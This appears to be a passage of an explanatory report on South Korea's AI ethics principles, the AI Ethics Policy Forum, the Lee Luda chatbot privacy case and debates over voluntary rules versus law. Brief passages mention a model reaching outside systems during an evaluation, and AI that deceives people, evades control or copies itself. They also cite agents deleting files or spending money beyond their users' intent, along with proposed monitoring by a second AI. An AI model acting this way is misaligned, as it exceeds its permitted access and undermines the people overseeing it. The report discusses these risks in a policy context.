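The principles also define "affected persons" to include people who never use a system themselves. If AI plays a part in a decision with serious consequences for someone, the supplier should explain the main reasons and provide a way to get the information needed to challenge the decision. If the invented lender chose to follow the principles, it would have to do this for the applicants it turned down. The 2020 text included only a general duty to try to improve explainability.

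Some of the new material is about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Under the reliability principle, AI should stay within its intended purpose and permitted access. A summary on the developer forum PyTorchKR quotes a footnote in the government's background material about a model that reached outside systems during a performance evaluation. The explanation of the safety principle mentions AI that deceives people, evades control or copies itself. The 2020 standards don't mention such risks.

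### Complaints about force and detail

*Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) reports two early criticisms of the principles. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, described them as a declaration of values with no sanctions and wanted more concrete codes for individual industries and services. An industry official said that companies had to do most of what the principles cover anyway.

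ZDNet Korea reports that participants at the August forum had already asked for more detail. Lee Ji-eun of the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy wanted procedures for people harmed by AI and independent audits inside companies. Yoon Myung, a consumer advocate who had discussed the draft checklist alongside Kim in 2021, warned against stopping at declarations. Kim Hyun-ju of the software industry association KOSA said companies mostly ask whether a rule applies to their service, and that small firms need a detailed guide and somewhere to take their questions.

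Others feared that the principles were too strong. Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety at Kakao, objected to including training data disclosure while legislators were still debating it, because the principles might influence the law. Under the final text, suppliers should still give necessary information, such as the source, when they use copyrighted material. Cho (2026), in *AI Ethics and the 'Free Lunch'*, describes a wider worry in industry that the principles could shape later checklists and legislation. That worry is reasonable, since the content of PACT did end up in a statute.

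Lee Jin-soo, the ministry's director general for AI policy planning, defended the principles as a "soft norm" that everyone should put into practice together, in contrast to law, which he called a "hard norm." His colleague Choi Woo-seok said that no additional regulation would be needed if people followed the principles properly, according to Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released*. Treating the principles as a soft norm explains why they carry no penalties, but companies still have a reason to comply, because widespread neglect would strengthen the case for regulation.

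The ministry largely agreed with critics that the national text lacked detail, and promised a guide with practical cases and a new self-checklist for companies in the second half of 2026. Some organisations did not wait for the guide. 박희범 (Park Hee-beom, 2026) reports in *NRF, 연구관리 행정 업무에 적용할 7개 AI 윤리원칙 제시* that on 7 September the National Research Foundation, a public funding agency, adopted its own seven principles for AI in research administration, based on the national text. Companies that still use the 2022 checklist are checking their products against ten requirements that the government has since replaced.

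## The AI Ethics Policy Forum and Kim's positions before November 2024

The May 2021 strategy that led to the self-checklist also called for a public forum on AI ethics, and the ministry launched the AI Ethics Policy Forum in February 2022. The forum gave companies a place to show outside experts how they were applying the ethics rules, but it had no power over them. ScatterLab, the maker of the Lee Luda chatbot, presented its own checklist there. Kim chaired the forum, though it is unclear when he started. His clearest public argument before he joined the institute was that South Korea needed an AI law soon.

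### Members, divisions and chair

The ministry announced the forum on 24 February 2022 and held its meetings with KISDI and TTA. The thirty first-term members came from industry, AI, ethics, education, law and the public sector, according to Cha, in *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'*. ("Iruda" is another romanisation of the chatbot's name.)

Cha's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Forum* describes the second meeting, on 8 June, where the forum's divisions reported on UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation, support for companies that want to make their AI reliable, and the state of AI ethics education. There were probably three divisions, one for each subject. The November 2021 seminar covered similar subjects, so the forum seems to have continued existing work.

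Korea AISI's biography of Kim gives no dates for his chairmanship, and neither of Cha's reports names a chair. Kim may well have led the forum from the start, but he could also have taken over at the start of a later term, so there is some doubt about whether he presided over the two meetings at which ScatterLab presented its checklist.

### How Lee Luda broke the law

For the first version of Lee Luda, ScatterLab trained a language model on real conversations and filled a database with sentences by women in their twenties. When a user typed a message, the model picked a fitting sentence from the database and sent it back whole instead of composing a reply. If a stored sentence contained somebody's name or address, a stranger could receive it word for word.

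Since 2020 the Personal Information Protection Act has let companies use pseudonymised data, in which people's identities are disguised, for scientific research without consent. Park and colleagues explain that the privacy authority rejected this exception for ScatterLab because the company had not done enough to disguise the people in the conversations, and because sending their sentences to the public through a chatbot was not scientific research. The penalties of April 2021 were the first case in which South Korean authorities treated a failure of AI governance as a breach of existing law.

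The scandal changed policy quickly. The ministry held its seminar on putting the ethics standards into practice on 2 February 2021, while the privacy authority was still investigating. In May the ministries cited Lee Luda in their strategy for trustworthy AI as an example of the unexpected problems AI can cause. Lee Luda had reached the South Korean public, while their other examples were two foreign demonstrations from 2018: a deepfake video of Barack Obama and a "psychopath" AI from MIT.

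Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* describes the controversy as the moment that "inaugurated nationwide discourses surrounding AI ethics". Specialists had been discussing AI ethics since at least 2017, so the claim is right only about nationwide discussion.

### ScatterLab's checklist

ScatterLab suspended the chatbot, later scrapped the model and built a new one. In early 2022 it announced ethics principles, a privacy policy and a policy on abusive conversations. Its main changes correspond fairly closely to what had gone wrong:

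| Problem in the first version | What the privacy authority did | What ScatterLab changed |
|---|---|---|
| It used conversations without proper consent | Imposed fines and corrective measures | Wrote a new privacy policy |
| The chatbot could repeat people's sentences in full | Rejected the research exception | Moved to a model that composes replies word by word |
| The chatbot made discriminatory and sexual remarks | Nothing that Park and colleagues report | Added a model to detect abuse and a system of penalties |

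At the June meeting, ScatterLab described the improvements in Lee Luda 2.0, then in a pilot phase, and presented a draft of the ethics checklist it intended to follow voluntarily. Its chief executive, Kim Jong-yun, brought the final draft to the third meeting on 26 August. Cha does not report whether forum members suggested changes in the eleven weeks between the two meetings, or what questions the checklist contained.

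The company also reported that the test version was 99.78% non-toxic on average. If that figure is the share of acceptable replies, about one reply in 450 was toxic. At that rate, a service with 100,000 users who each receive 50 replies a day would send 11,000 toxic replies daily. That could still be a great improvement on the first version, and the figure is more useful than a "yes" on a checklist. ScatterLab launched the new version in October 2022.

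Two other companies presented at the August meeting. Wrtn Technologies showed a draft ethics checklist for its AI writing tool, and Alchera, which makes video recognition software, reported on a technical check of its wildfire detection system. Wrtn may have started with a checklist because the ways a writing tool could harm someone are much harder to count than a wildfire detector's missed fires and false alarms.

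The ministry planned to turn these results, and the difficulties companies had reported, into candidate checklists for chatbots, crisis detection and writing tools that other companies in each field could use. This would have partly met KISDI's 2018 complaint that ethics rules were too general. It also meant that companies would supply much of the material for rules about their own products. ScatterLab knew better than any official how its chatbot had failed, but a company is unlikely to propose a checklist item that it doesn't meet.

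In May 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily, the ministry still listed the forum among its policy tools, and companies showed how they had applied the self-checklist to chatbots, writing and video. The examples no longer included crisis detection.

### Whether a new forum replaced it

The same ministry launched the AI Social Policy Forum in April 2026, with KISDI again a co-organiser, so it looks like a successor to the earlier forum. But DigitalToday does not mention the earlier forum in its report of the launch, and the ministry cited the tenth anniversary of the AlphaGo match and the changes AI is bringing across society as its reasons for the new one.

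The new forum also has a wider scope, with subcommittees on technology and norms, co-prosperity and innovation, and society and trust. NIA has replaced TTA as the other co-organiser, which suggests less interest in engineering. Lee Sang-wook, the chair, said he would turn the issues into "the language of social consensus".

A month before the new forum, the ministry had given a separate panel the job of drafting the 2026 ethics principles, as DigitalToday's *Science ministry launches advisory panel to draft AI ethics principles* reports. The ministry therefore seems to have split the old forum's subject between two bodies, whether or not it ever formally closed the old forum.

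### Kim's case for a law

In April 2024 Kim, then president of the IAAE, argued for legislation in The Asia Business Daily's *AI Framework Law Must Be Hastened for Global Competition*. He said South Korean AI companies had been in a "regulatory blind spot" and "may encounter unexpected obstacles when entering overseas markets such as Europe".

This commercial argument works only if the South Korean law's duties are similar enough to those in the European Union's AI Act that a company can prepare once for both markets. The European law applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and a South Korean law can't exempt them. Kim seems to have had this in mind. At the opening of his institute on 27 November 2024, he said he hoped the AI Basic Act would pass and "be compatible with" the European law, The Asia Business Daily reports.

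The argument is weaker for a company that sells only in South Korea, because it would bear the costs of a European-style law and gain nothing abroad. Some South Korean critics also objected to the European approach itself, which sorts AI systems into prohibited and high-risk types. They argued that the evidence for these categories was too weak, so a law based on them could regulate too much or too little.

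When Kim spoke, a combined AI bill had stalled in the National Assembly. Industry objected to its strict requirements for high-risk AI, while civil society groups objected to its general approach of permitting AI first and regulating it afterwards. Kim's call for speed does not place him on either side, since the Assembly could have passed either a strict or a lenient law quickly. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

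Kim's official biography credits him with contributing to the Act. This could mean anything from drafting clauses to arguing for a law in the press, and only his public advocacy is clear. It is also hard to tell how much he thought companies should do voluntarily once a law existed.

Chairing a forum on voluntary ethics is consistent with asking for a law, because a general AI law would still leave many ethical decisions to companies. In the Lee Luda case, the privacy law dealt with the data, but ScatterLab had to decide what to do about the chatbot's offensive remarks.

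### Self-regulation and "ethics washing"

Ministry officials defended self-regulation throughout the forum's first years. Eom Yeol, the ministry's AI policy officer, said in August 2022 that "efforts by companies themselves to practice AI ethics are crucial" to gaining public trust without holding back innovation. Vice minister Park Yoon-kyu went further in May 2023, linking ethics and reliability to "the survival of companies".

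The Lee Luda case partly supports the vice minister's view, because ScatterLab had to withdraw its product after a public outcry. Voluntary rules can also be faster to write. Legislators spent seven years on AI bills before one passed, while ScatterLab had a final draft of its checklist six months after the forum began.

Larger companies have set up permanent structures. Kakao has a Technology Ethics Committee that checks its services against AI norms. LG AI Research works with ten LG affiliates on detailed guidelines for each. In December 2022, Naver published case studies of how it had applied its principles.

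Critics of such efforts accuse companies of "ethics washing", or publishing principles to look responsible and avoid regulation while changing little. Committees and case studies do not refute the charge, because the company chooses the committee's members and the cases. It would be better evidence if a company delayed or changed a product at real cost because of its own rules. ScatterLab changed its product only after a scandal and a fine, so its checklist is poor evidence that companies act without outside pressure.

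Defenders can reply that the fine did not cover the discriminatory remarks and that ScatterLab worked to address them anyway. This is a fair point about the limits of privacy law, but it is less convincing as an argument against an AI law, which could require testing chatbots for such remarks.

Civil society groups wanted duties of that kind. In November 2020, a month before Lee Luda was released, the Consumers Union of Korea published a bill of consumer rights for the age of AI. It included compensation or other relief for damage, which voluntary checklists do not provide. In May 2021, 120 organisations jointly demanded policies and laws that would guarantee human rights, safety and democracy.

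Their case is strongest where the person harmed is not the customer. Lee Luda's users could punish ScatterLab by leaving. But the company had used messages from people who had shared them with its other services and might never have opened the chatbot. Leaving those services would not have removed their messages from the database, so they needed an authority that could investigate and order changes. Voluntary checklists are more promising for problems that users can see for themselves, such as rude replies.

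The dispute has continued despite the AI Basic Act. In November 2026 a coalition of civil society groups held a forum in Seoul on the "publicness" and accountability of AI. In its announcement, the Digital Justice Network called for putting the rights of affected people at the centre and warned against letting industry and policy interests alone set the direction.

A month later, Jeon Chang-bae of the IAAE complained that South Korea regulates AI less than the United States or China and called for a central body responsible for safety, according to the headline of Park Sang-hyuk's interview. The comparison is debatable because South Korea, unlike the United States, has a general AI law in force.

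### Kim's remarks in 2025 and 2026

As director, Kim has faced the limits of voluntary cooperation himself. In January 2025 The Asia Business Daily reported that his institute would not publish its evaluation results. Kim said that institutes used different criteria and tools, and that international standardisation would be an important task. Confidentiality may make companies more willing to take part, but the public must then rely on what the companies choose to disclose, much as with a self-checklist.

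Kim's 2025 slides give Google as an example of voluntary restraint. They quote Alphabet executives as telling the Financial Times magazine that Google had built a more powerful AI platform than ChatGPT but could not release it until it found a way to control the social and ethical risks. Google opened its own chatbot to the public within four months of ChatGPT's release, so the example also shows how quickly restraint can end when a competitor releases first.

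He then turned to misuse and AI agents. In October 2025 he said that safety institutes were shifting their focus from theoretical threats to security risks such as malicious use (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). By November 2026 he was also warning about unintended harm. He told Kim Dong-won that an agent with wider permissions than its user realises might delete files or spend money, and that this could harm someone who has never used AI. He wanted people to set an agent's permissions in advance and approve any important action that is hard to undo. Because no one can watch every step, he also wanted a second AI to monitor the agent, and logs that let investigators work out whether the user's instruction or the AI's judgement was at fault.

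Several of these ideas go back to Seoul PACT. Human approval is a form of controllability, and the logs would help establish responsibility after an accident, a problem the accountability principle left open. Kim also still gives ordinary people a part in AI safety. On 12 November 2026, the ministry and the institute launched a group of 80 volunteers who report errors and risks, and a public reporting portal may open in early 2027. He also remains concerned about exporters. He wants other countries to accept South Korean evaluation results so that companies don't have to repeat similar tests in each market, and he told Kim Dong-won that domestic evaluation should not become another burden on them.
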